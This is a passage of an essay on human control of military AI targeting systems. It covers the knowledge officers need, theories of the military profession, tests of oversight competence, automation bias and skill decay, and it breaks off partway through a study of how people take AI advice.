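Wood argues that a person does not have to supervise a weapon while it operates. The argument concerns weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch, which a user can still limit beforehand by choosing the range and payload, the time and place of the attack, and the sensor readings that must agree before the weapon fires. In Wood's main example, an anti-tank weapon recognises heavy vehicles by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A user who knows this keeps it away from building sites, or uses it at night when farmers are not in the fields. In Wood's terms, the weapon then extends the user's will, much as a thermostat does once someone has set the temperature.

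Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to a system that includes the human operators, so the machine itself doesn't have to understand moral reasons. They accept that a commander who knows a weapon's limits can control it even though the weapon cannot understand the law. This answers the objection that the thermostat fails the tracking condition because it cannot detect that a sick colleague is coming and needs a warmer room, even though its owner clearly controls it.

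Wood writes that "competence is key" and that users must know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do.

Wood is more worried about decision-support systems than about autonomous weapons, because people who defer to decision-support systems hand over their will to the software even though they formally make every choice. This contrast seems too sharp, since an officer can copy an autonomous weapon's settings from a template without thinking, and an analyst can check each of a decision-support system's recommendations against separate sources. Wood concedes that design and training affect how far people defer.

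In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", similar to the advance care directive in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would sign it to authorise in advance what a system may do when events move too fast for human thought, as in cyber defence, or too slowly for human attention, as on a long undersea patrol. Devitt holds that people are responsible only for what they could reasonably foresee, so those who sign would first have to work with the system in trials, exercises and simulations. The simulations would slow down a fast system so that people could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one so that they stayed alert.

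The medical comparison is also limited here because a commander's directive, unlike a patient's, concerns other people, and a machine carries it out rather than a doctor who can still use judgment. Officers also change posts. If one commander spends months in simulations and signs the directive before leaving, the successor who launches the system may understand it no better than the uninformed commander at harvest time. The successor would need similar preparation, or at least the authority and knowledge to suspend the directive.

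### How much knowledge, and whose

| Account | Who must know | What they must know |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Each person who decides, for their own part | Enough about the target, weapon and context to act lawfully |
| Roff and Moyes | The commander of each attack | The outcome sought, the technology and the context |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | At least one person in design or use; in practice, commanders too | The system's abilities and effects, and their own responsibility |
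| Wood | Whoever deploys the system | Its limits, and how to restrict its use to suit them |
| Devitt | Those who authorise its actions in advance | Its behaviour, learned through trials and simulation |

None of these accounts requires officers to be able to build the software, and none sets a threshold that an examiner could apply. Roff and Moyes admit that it may be hard to specify in detail what counts as sufficient. The disagreement about who must have the knowledge matters more for military schools. If Roff and Moyes are right, every officer who commands an attack needs it, including fairly junior ones. On Wood's account, an armed force might manage with a smaller number of well-prepared officers who set the limits for many weapons.

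NATO researchers have recently favoured spreading control across an organisation. *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, which NATO released in January 2026, presents the findings of a research group on human factors. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group treats control as part of a complex system of people and technology that needs attention throughout an AI system's life. The group's 17 possible approaches include organisational training, technical design and measures to improve situational awareness.

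This fits the split team better than any theory based on one fully informed commander. It also shares the split team's risk that, when control belongs to the whole organisation, each member can assume someone else understands the software. A headquarters could guard against this by naming, for each program it uses, the person who knows its faults and the officer who must consult that person before a strike.

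## Expertise in theories of the military profession

A headquarters can name the person who knows a program's faults, but that person may well work for the company that sold it. Whether this matters depends partly on why a society lets officers make decisions about the use of force. Sociologists and political scientists have studied that question using the theory of professions, which are occupations, such as medicine and law, whose members use their own judgment in work that outsiders can't easily check.

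### Why societies trust officers with force

The US armed forces hold nuclear weapons, run their own system of military justice and have wide discretion over lethal force on the missions they receive. *The Profession of Arms* (Swain and Pierce, 2017), a chapter of a handbook for American officers, describes these privileges as one side of an exchange. Society gives a profession discretion because it trusts the members to apply knowledge that others lack reliably and honourably, and it can withdraw that discretion if the trust fails.

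*Trusting AI*, a US Army War College study by Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023), explains how AI complicates the exchange. Patients usually can't tell whether a doctor has given them the best possible treatment, so they trust that doctors are competent and put patients first. If the doctor uses AI to make a diagnosis, the patient also has to trust the machine and the doctor's ability to assess it. The patient has no good reason to trust the diagnosis if the doctor lacks that ability, even if the doctor is honest and otherwise skilled. The American public is in a similar position when an officer approves targets that software has found.

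### Huntington and the management of violence

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that officers form a profession because they have three characteristics. *Expertise* is specialised knowledge that takes long education and experience to acquire. *Responsibility* is the duty to use it for society's benefit. *Corporateness* is their sense of being a group apart, and in practice they have a large say over who joins and advances. Huntington called the officer's expertise "the management of violence", a phrase he took from Harold Lasswell. This expertise covers organising, equipping and training a force, planning its activities and directing its operations.

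Officers can do all this without knowing how their equipment works inside. Huntington recognised that armed forces employ engineers, pilots and communications experts, but he regarded their skills as auxiliary to the officer's, as a laboratory technician's are to a doctor's. On this view, an officer who relies on a vendor's software to recognise a missile store in a satellite image is still exercising judgment, because the software does only technical work and the officer manages the violence by deciding whether to destroy the store.

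The comparison with medicine is limited, though, because doctors still have to know how often a test is wrong. Huntington (1963) also thought the officer's expertise was changing, and wrote in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* that since 1945 technology had made managing violence "increasingly skilled, complex, and difficult."

Targeting software also contains choices that only look technical. Suppose the vendor's engineers set a program to flag a building as a missile store whenever its confidence exceeds 70 per cent. A lower threshold would flag more real missile stores but also more grain depots. Setting the threshold therefore means deciding how many wrongly flagged depots to accept to avoid missing one missile store, which is a decision about managing violence. If the officers don't know that anyone chose the threshold, the engineers have made that decision for them. The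 Army did not select those engineers or educate them as officers, so the public's reasons for trusting officers don't apply to the engineers.

### Janowitz's three kinds of officer

The sociologist Morris Janowitz distinguished three types of officer in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). The *heroic leader* is a warrior who values honour and tradition. The *military manager* is pragmatic, consults others and weighs the immediate mission against longer-term goals. The *military technologist* seeks to master a specialist field. These types are simplified, and a real officer may combine them. *The Military Profession, Professional Mastery and Military Thinking*, an essay in the Australian Army Journal, explains that Janowitz thought armed forces needed all three, in a balance that varies with rank.

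Janowitz expected new weapons to make armed forces more dependent on civilian technicians and to force traditional leaders to share power with experts. But in *Military Mission* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), he observed that the military still rejected the civilian engineer as its model. Its ideal was a commander who could organise the talents of specialists for any contingency.

For Janowitz, a commander can exercise judgment over software that only specialists understand, provided the commander organises those specialists. For example, a commander might ask the vendor's engineer where the program performs worst, get a second opinion from an intelligence analyst and take two buildings off the target list. A commander who approves the list because the engineer vouches for it has also used a specialist, but has added no judgment.

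Armed forces could reduce their dependence on vendors by training more technologists of their own. According to the Australian essay, however, officers who specialise may be unable to keep up the wider study that mastery of the military profession requires. Janowitz thought such officers could reach high office but might first have to change their skills and outlook. If few of them reach it, the armed force will have experts who understand the program but lack the authority to stop a strike.

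### Abbott on rivals for jurisdiction

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professions as competing for *jurisdiction*, the recognised right to diagnose and solve a class of problems. Doctors have jurisdiction over illness, for instance, but have had to defend parts of it against pharmacists, psychologists and others. A new technology can start such a contest by creating tasks that another occupation performs better.

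Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In targeting, diagnosis is identifying a building as a missile store. Inference is using that fact and the commander's aims to decide what to do, such as striking the store before a bridge, and treatment is the strike. A decision-support system can take over much of the diagnosis and, if it ranks targets, some of the inference, but the officer keeps the authority to order the strike.

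Abbott also observed that the boundaries between occupations are often clearer in law than in the workplace, where people do whatever the job requires. A nurse on a busy night shift, for example, may make decisions that officially belong to a doctor. Military jurisdiction may be shifting in the same way. In law, and probably in the public's mind, the decision to strike belongs entirely to officers, and the official record names only them. Abbott's theory implies that, inside the headquarters, officers now share that judgment with the engineers who built and adjusted the software.

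Armed forces have lost jurisdiction before. Swain and Pierce point to the consulting firms that compete with senior officers to advise the government, and to the private security companies that have taken over many of soldiers' tasks since 2001. Unlike these rivals, a software vendor does not claim to be better at waging war, so an armed force could give up part of its jurisdiction without debating whether it should.

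### AI in the Army's expert knowledge

Pfaff and colleagues at the War College tried to determine what officers would need to know to keep that jurisdiction. For two years they observed exercises of the XVIII Airborne Corps, which was testing commercial AI for finding targets. During an early exercise, the corps commander, Lieutenant General Erik Kurilla, had asked, "How do I trust this system?" Army doctrine divides the profession's expert knowledge into four fields, and they found that AI affects all four.

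| Field | What it covers | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Military-technical | Fighting effectively | Judging the data, the program's performance and its weaknesses |
| Human development | Recruiting, educating and certifying soldiers | Finding people with AI skills and assigning them where units need them |
| Ethical | The norms for using force | Deciding how much risk to accept, and who answers for errors |
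| Political-cultural | Relations with government, society and partners | Working with vendors and managing expectations of cleaner, quicker wars |

One of their examples calls for both technical and ethical expertise. A program reports an 80 per cent probability that an object is a tank. The other 20 per cent could be almost anything. Where there are few civilians, a commander might reasonably fire. If the program could easily mistake a school bus for a tank, and school buses use the road, 80 per cent may not be enough. The commander therefore has to know what else the object might be and what else is on the road.

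The researchers propose giving commanders a dial to set how much risk they will accept. A controller would use that setting and the program's confidence in each identification to determine how closely people must check it. Even at the lowest level of checking, a leader would review each target before ordering fire. An officer would thus regain something like the 70 per cent decision. But a program trained on pictures of tanks in the desert can misidentify tanks in snow with high confidence, and the controller might then call for less checking when the commander needs more. Someone must therefore still know whether the program suits the terrain.

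The study also found that the Army had few such people and limited access to the software. The government owned the algorithms' input data and output, but it did not own the algorithms or have direct access to them. Pfaff and colleagues were concerned about permanent dependence on civilian expertise rather than this arrangement itself, since few people at a corps headquarters, if any, could have understood or altered the algorithms anyway. They argue that if civilians supply most of the expertise needed to defend the country, the military will probably become a "technocratic bureaucracy" that manages other people's skills.

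A search of Army personnel records for three new AI skill codes found three officers with one of the codes and none with the other two. The search probably missed some people, and a commander looking for help would have missed them too, because officers whom the Army had sent to study AI so that they could teach at West Point did not necessarily have a code.

### Officers as the responsible agents

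If expertise is scarce, armed forces have to decide whom to teach first. Kuennen (2023), in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, argues for starting with commissioned officers, especially those who will command. Pentagon courses on responsible AI had mostly been aimed at senior leaders, product managers and developers. Kuennen describes a workshop in Texas where cadets, students, philosophers and Air Force personnel discussed a case in which a target-identification tool had contributed to civilian deaths. They debated for half an hour whether the analyst, the developers, the senior leaders or the operator was most responsible, before a young officer said it was the commander.

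Kuennen gives three grounds for agreeing. The constitutional ground is the Appointments Clause, which has the president appoint officers of the United States, generally with the Senate's consent. Commanders use military force on the government's behalf as extensions of the president's authority, and they are answerable under international law for their subordinates' crimes. The ethical ground, taken from Huntington, is that officers owe society a service in return for its trust. The practical ground is that AI spreads responsibility over so many people that someone has to accept it for the result, and the commander has the final say over whether to use the system.

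These grounds establish who has authority and who should answer for its use, but they don't show that commanders understand what they authorise. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which human operators absorb the blame for outcomes they did not truly control. Holding commanders responsible while educating only developers would create this problem. Kuennen's argument therefore strongly supports educating commanders, but it does little to justify blaming those who haven't been taught. It also has less bearing on the enlisted and civilian analysts who often see the software's output first.

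Kuennen wants this education to develop character as well as technical knowledge, through open discussion, practice with AI in realistic exercises and regular reminders of ethical principles. Officers who don't feel responsible for what their teams do with AI may never use what they know. An officer who has heard about the snow problem but doesn't want to delay the attack needs character more than further technical training. Technical knowledge is still necessary, because even a conscientious officer has no particular reason to hesitate without having heard of the problem.

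### Aviation, nuclear weapons and cyber

Sceptics can reply that officers have adapted to new technologies before. Armed forces absorbed aircraft, nuclear weapons and cyber operations, though most generals still cannot design a jet engine, a warhead or a computer virus. Pfaff and colleagues accept that much about AI is not new, and that soldiers learned over time to use the crossbow, the tank and the aeroplane.

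Armed forces absorbed aviation by making many pilots officers, and the US Army created a separate cyber branch in 2014. The US Navy trains the officers who command its nuclear submarines in reactor engineering, while Britain's Royal Navy leaves the reactor to specialist engineer officers on board. The British arrangement supports the sceptics' claim that a captain can delegate technical knowledge, but the specialist is an officer in the captain's own crew rather than a vendor's employee.

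Officers lost part of their jurisdiction when nuclear weapons arrived. Swain and Pierce recount that nobody in uniform had experience of using them to deter a war, so economists, game theorists and political scientists could claim to know more. Civilians wrote the classic works on nuclear strategy, and presidents and their aides supervised the military more closely. Much of the authority passed to elected leaders and their advisers, so humans kept control. Because a profession can lose jurisdiction without people losing control to machines, each loss has to be shown separately.

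*Trusting AI* contrasts the atomic bomb, for which expertise lay within the defence department, with AI, for which it lies mostly in industry and universities. This exaggerates the difference, since many of the bomb's designers were university physicists. However, they worked on an Army project, and the government owned the result.

*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* gives the sceptics a better answer, which is that AI encourages officers to delegate steps in the decision itself. Aircraft, nuclear weapons and cyber tools changed what officers could do but left people clearly in charge of decisions. A bomber, for example, carries out a commander's choice of target, while targeting software helps make that choice, often by a process that nobody in the headquarters can follow.

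Even this difference is one of degree, since automatic close-in guns have chosen which missiles to shoot at for decades, and Australian artillery units let computers work out how to aim. According to the article, someone checks the computer's data by hand against maps and safety limits before the gunners fire. The check works because the gunners have a second way to reach the answer and still know how to use it. An analyst can sometimes check a flagged building in the same way, by reading the original images, but only if the software has not already replaced that skill. The article recommends that staff practise working without the software in "AI-off" drills and that leaders draw up their own plans to compare with the machine's.

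### What officers must own and what they can delegate

Huntington's theory makes officers responsible for deciding the purpose of a strike and how much harm to accept for it. Commanders therefore need to know where a program already contains such a choice, as in the 70 per cent figure, and to make that choice themselves. They also need to notice when conditions no longer match those of the program's tests. On Janowitz's account, they need to be able to question specialists and recognise an inadequate answer.

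Officers can leave the design of models, most of the programming and the security of networks to others. Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, has written that "warfighters need to know how to code", which the Australian article calls an exaggeration. Pfaff and colleagues go further than the article and want soldiers to curate the data the programs learn from. But they add that no one person can hold all the necessary knowledge, so this is mainly a job for the staff.

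The armed forces have to keep some expertise in-house even though no individual commander needs it. If only the vendor can test its software, officers have no independent grounds for rejecting the software's recommendations, and their jurisdiction is mostly nominal. When the vendor changes a model, a specialist who answers to the commander should have the access and skill to test it on known targets before anyone uses the next target list.

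## The competencies that oversight requires

Rules that ask for "trained" or "competent" personnel seldom spell out what those people must be able to do. The European Union's AI Act is more specific than most. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, Article 14 says that the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The Act exempts military systems and sets no pass mark, but an examiner could at least start from its list. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* also warns that outsiders can usually see only whether an organisation assigned and trained someone, which is weak evidence that the person could override a wrong output.

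An armed force could base its own list of competencies on six abilities. Different people in the chain of command need different abilities, and an examiner can test each one separately.

### Knowing where the system works

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares a machine-learning model to a curve fitted through known points. The curve stays near the truth where the points are close together but can stray far from it in the gaps, and it still gives an answer for every input. Engineers usually measure accuracy on examples held back from the same data, so a figure of 95 per cent holds only while the battlefield resembles those examples.

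Officers therefore need to know which terrain, seasons, sensors and enemy tactics the tests covered, and how failures may appear outside those conditions. Some failures can look like successes. In one of Stadelmann and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a program ranks a site highly because it matches hostile sites from earlier conflicts, although the site now serves civilian logistics. Other failures may produce no visible sign. A program that flags sudden changes, for example, can miss a slow shift in movement that would worry an experienced analyst. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes another kind of omission, in which a model working on one task leaves out hazards that it would otherwise report. For example, a program searching for missile launchers might not report the ambulance beside one.

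CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) suggests that commanders ask whether a system has a well-defined scope and whether its predictions rest on physical laws or on guesses about people. A program that predicts where a shell will land deserves more trust than one that predicts where an enemy column will go next week.

Operators and analysts need to know a system's limits in more detail than commanders do because they see its outputs first. An examiner could give them recommendations the system made inside and outside the conditions it was tested in, and score whether they check the right ones. Asking them to recite the limits would mostly test memory.

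### Reading scores and error rates

A confidence score of 80 per cent should mean that the program is right in eight out of ten such cases. Engineers call a program *calibrated* if this holds. But a program can be well calibrated on one set of images and badly overconfident on another, so officers can trust the score only as far as the latest check in similar conditions supports it.

Error rates are easy to misread because the share of a program's flags that are correct also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common real targets are. Suppose a program examines 10,000 objects, of which 500 are military, and flags 90 per cent of the military objects and 5 per cent of the others. It produces 450 correct flags and 475 false ones, because 5 per cent of the 9,500 non-military objects is 475.

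Two hypothetical reviewers then check the 925 flags. The weaker one rejects 10 per cent of the false flags and 1 per cent of the true ones. The stronger one rejects 80 per cent of the false flags and 10 per cent of the true ones.

| | True flags left | False flags left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| With the weaker reviewer | about 446 | about 428 | 51% |
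| With the stronger reviewer | 405 | 95 | 81% |

Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but the weaker reviewer barely changes the result. The stronger reviewer improves it more but discards 45 real targets in the process, and neither reviewer recovers the 50 that the program never flagged.

If the force moves to an area where only 50 of the 10,000 objects are military, the same program produces 45 correct flags and about 498 false ones, so 8 per cent of its flags are correct. The stronger reviewer raises this only to 29 per cent, so most of the approved targets are now wrong, although neither the software nor the reviewer has got worse.

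The chance of an error also grows with the length of a list. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection model that judged 95 per cent of single images correctly but had to assess items made up of as many as 30 images. For a 30-image item, the chance of at least one mistake was 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. If errors are independent, a commander who approves lists of 30 targets, each 95 per cent likely to be correct, should expect about four in five lists to contain at least one wrong target.

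Analysts and targeting staff should be able to do these calculations, and a written test is enough to assess whether they can. Commanders need to know enough to ask how many of the last hundred flags in this area were correct, and to be wary if nobody has counted.

### Checking the age and source of the data

The US Army has already seen a harmless version of this problem. Stenson reports in *Army embraces AI to speed knowledge to force* that an AI tool used an outdated manual to write a question for a doctrine test. The user caught the error only because they were an expert on the topic.

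An analyst assessing a target has to find out when a sensor took the image and when someone last confirmed what the building was for, because a recent image can carry an outdated label. The analyst must also check whether sources that seem to agree are independent. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that a human reviewer and a second model can make the same mistake if both consulted the same faulty reference. In war, the enemy may have planted that reference.

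Checking whether the records in a target file are still current falls mainly to analysts and targeting staff, though a commander should be able to ask for a record's date and get an answer. An examiner could test this skill by planting an expired record in an otherwise sound target file and seeing who finds it in the time a real case would allow. If nobody finds it because the screen doesn't show dates, the designers are at fault.

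### Doing the task without the machine

In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Reid (2026) asks the US Army to draw a "competence line". Leaders would decide which tasks to give to machines, which to share with them, and which tasks soldiers must still be able to do alone, then train and assess soldiers accordingly. An image analyst would probably have to be able to interpret raw images unaided, and a Patriot crew to judge a radar track unaided. A general needs neither skill but should be able to form a plan without the software, in order to have something to compare the software's plan with.

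Gan and Gan offer the most practical way to test this. The examiner plants known errors in cases that experts have otherwise verified, then tests people with and without the automated aid. False alarms must count as well as hits, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Signal detection theory combines the two in a single index:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and a *d′* of zero means the reviewer does no better than chance. Rejecting a false flag counts as a hit and rejecting a true one counts as a false alarm, so the stronger hypothetical reviewer scores about 2.1 and the weaker one about 1.0. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases estimates *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. Such a test would probably distinguish these two reviewers but would miss a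 small decline in a reviewer's score over a year.

### Judging whether to strike

Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser answers "should we?" A lawful strike can still split a coalition, anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, or lose the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence.

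Software can contribute facts and estimates to both questions. But the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) argues that the law of war requires judgments about context that nobody can convert into formulas or numbers. A program may estimate that a strike will kill six civilians, but it can't settle whether six is excessive. The officer has to recognize that the estimate leaves this question open, and then decide it.

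The commander is responsible for this judgment, with help from both advisers. Analysts need enough of it to recognise that a school next door matters and to report it. There is no answer key, but an examiner could test officers by giving them the same case twice with one relevant fact changed, such as whether the market beside the target is open. Officers whose decision and reasons stay the same probably aren't judging the facts. The examiner could also change only the machine's recommendation, to see whether the officers' legal reasoning changes too.

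### Being ready and able to refuse

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the motivation to do the job properly. Tiredness can weaken self-control even in a well-educated officer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

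Schools can't give people the authority to halt a strike, because a superior has to grant it, but they can teach people how to halt one and get them used to doing it. This practice may matter more than it seems. The weaker hypothetical reviewer has some skill but rarely rejects anything. On the standard signal-detection model, if this reviewer became as willing to reject flags as the stronger one, without learning anything new, they would catch about 41 per cent of the false flags, and the share of correct flags would rise to 59 per cent. More teaching about machine learning wouldn't produce that gain if the reviewer mainly worries about delaying the commander.

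Everyone who can stop a strike, including junior operators, must be ready to refuse. An exercise could test this with a short deadline, a flawed recommendation and a superior who wants that recommendation approved. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends simulated planning exercises with mandatory periods of reflection to counter automation bias. Examiners should also look at what happens afterwards to people who refuse, especially those who turn out to be wrong.

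| Role | Minimum ability | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Read the raw material unaided; know the program's usual errors; date the evidence | Planted errors, with and without the software |
| Operator | Notice when conditions leave the tested range; stop the system | Simulator drill with an unannounced fault |
| Targeting staff | Estimate how many entries on a list are wrong; trace each to its source | Calculation and audit of a sample list |
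| Legal and policy advisers | Separate estimates from judgments of law and purpose | Paired cases with one fact changed |
| Commander | Question the tests and the checks; weigh the harm; refuse | Exercise with a flawed list and pressure to approve |
| Technical specialist | Test a changed model on known targets and explain the result | Briefing a commander, who then has to use it |

### The ironies of automation

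A person who passes these tests may not pass them two years later. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial operators. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to deal with whatever the designers didn't foresee. This is the hardest part of the job, and people used to prepare for it by doing the routine work. A more reliable machine gives them fewer chances to practise before it fails.

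*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the same irony applies to AI agents, and that people who always use them may never acquire the expertise they would need to take over. Losing a skill is easier to detect than never gaining it because, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) notes about medical training, a decline shows up against earlier assessments in which the person did well. A new analyst who has used the software from the start has no earlier score, so units would have to test recruits before giving them access.

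Gan and Gan modelled the irony in economic terms. An organisation pays for practice and training to reduce errors, and an automated checker also catches errors. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker works, so the organisation spends less on skill. In their simulation, an organisation with a mediocre checker detects 86.8 per cent of errors normally and 75.0 per cent at the moment the checker fails. With an excellent checker, it detects 99.3 per cent normally but only 21.5 per cent when the checker fails. These figures depend on parameters that Gan and Gan chose. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because, with a better checker, more practice would prevent too few errors to justify its cost. That trade-off is worse for an armed force whose enemy can choose when to jam the software.

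Promising to retrain people after a failure doesn't keep their skill adequate until the training takes effect. If skill falls by 10 per cent a month and new training takes four months to help, a unit must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill it needs.

### Skill decay

Gan and Gan recount older research which found that unused skills fade faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. Airline pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Rank and years of service may likewise be poor evidence that an officer can still interpret an image.

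Some civil regulators therefore set a minimum amount of practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. An armed force could require its analysts to check a certain number of images unaided each quarter, though it would have to choose the number by testing how quickly analysts' skills decline without practice.

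The best-known recent evidence that AI causes such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas and other growths that may become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures performed without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection and that other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, did not significantly decline.

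A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through more than 5,000 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 per cent after, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the AI hadn't measurably helped them while they used it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors did better with the AI. Once it was gone, their results didn't differ significantly from their starting results, after adjustment for differences between patients, so there was no clear sign that they had lost skill or learned from the AI.

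Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of cause but cover much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the better-controlled of two such experiments, the group that had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, against 77 per cent for the others. Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may partly reflect existing differences between them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles,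 where people who requested help did worse once it was removed.

A fifteen-minute experiment with fractions can't show that an analyst with ten years' experience will forget how to read an image. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such experiments don't establish lasting skill loss, and cites a study that found no later decline. There is therefore better evidence that people fail to learn skills than that they forget them, so junior officers and new analysts are the greater concern. AI could displace a lot of their practice. SCSP's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, a study of 131 officer specialties, estimates that existing AI tools could heavily affect up to 64 per cent of the daily workload in some of them.

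### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that moral judgment can decay in a similar way, which she calls *moral deskilling*. On her view, people learn to weigh mercy against danger, or to notice that a case differs from the usual one, by making such decisions repeatedly and living with the results, and they lose that practice if machines take over the decisions. Vallor has applied the idea to autonomous weapons and military virtue. An officer might remember every rule on proportionality but no longer feel any need to ask whether a particular strike justifies the harm it would cause.

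The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that officers develop this ability by exercising independent judgment, and that constant deference to software wears it away. They want academies to make officers write down their reasoning and to organise regular challenges to that reasoning.

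This is plausible, but the evidence is much thinner than for technical skills. The colonoscopy studies could measure skill by counting polyps, but nobody has a comparable measure of good moral judgment. Most officers also spend most of their careers at peace and rarely decide whom to kill, so much of their moral practice already comes from exercises and discussion. If AI saves a staff two hours of sorting images, the commander could use that time to think harder about the target, but only if the headquarters doesn't use it to work on more targets.

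### Broad education or knowledge of one system

Karyoti (2026), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, argues that all officers, including those who won't work closely with new technology, need a broad set of competencies for it. These include solving problems, managing uncertainty, deciding how far to trust intelligence that an enemy may have manipulated, and understanding how technology, organisation and doctrine affect one another. Karyoti would teach these competencies in a separate track at the intermediate level. The case for breadth is strongest for officers who change posts every few years and will meet systems that don't yet exist. But Karyoti offers no test results showing that the competencies carry over from one system to another.

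*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the competencies needed to oversee one military AI system carry over very far to others. It surveys military systems and finds that the label "AI" covers technologies with quite different risks. A facial-recognition program may misidentify people, so its user has to think about false matches and bias. A program that transcribes and summarises intercepted radio calls may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat, so the person checking it needs to know the dialect. For a missile that picks its final target within limits a human has set, the main concern is reliability. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile was trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate would fill less than ten hours of film. They ask whether that is enough.

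Oversight also depends on what people do with an output. Wood and colleagues note that an intelligence program and a target-recommending program can make the same mistake, but using the second tempts people to hand over the decision about who might die. Learning to supervise a maintenance program does little to prepare an officer for that temptation.

Stadelmann and colleagues' argument is about how to debate and regulate AI, and it doesn't imply that general education is useless. They think everyone involved needs a basic understanding of machine learning, because it gives them realistic expectations that experience with a particular system can then refine. An officer who knows that models fail on inputs unlike their training data will ask what that data covered. Answering that question requires knowledge of the particular system, and the answer can change with the next update.

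Analysts and operators therefore need system-specific instruction first, and should requalify when the software changes significantly. Commanders, who may receive the output of several programs in one morning, benefit more from broad knowledge and a specialist they can consult. An examiner could test whether broad knowledge transfers by giving officers an hour with an unfamiliar program and its test report, then asking where they would refuse to use it. If graduates of a general course do no better on this test than officers who never took it, the course isn't preparing them for oversight.

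## Experiments on how cadets, officers and the public use AI advice

In most experiments on AI advice, people make a judgment, receive advice from software and decide whether to change their minds. Such experiments can measure automation bias and algorithm aversion, but they reveal less about what causes those tendencies, and most do not directly test the effect of teaching.

### A little knowledge of AI

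In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, and people who know a little to overrate their own understanding (the Dunning-Kruger effect) and rely on AI too much. People who know a lot would rely on it about as much as was warranted.

They tested this theory on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and published the final article in 2024. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their country's forces or an enemy's from a few features, such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received an identification from an AI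 algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether this advice was correct, and varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a predicted 20 per cent chance of switching answers after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent further up the index and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

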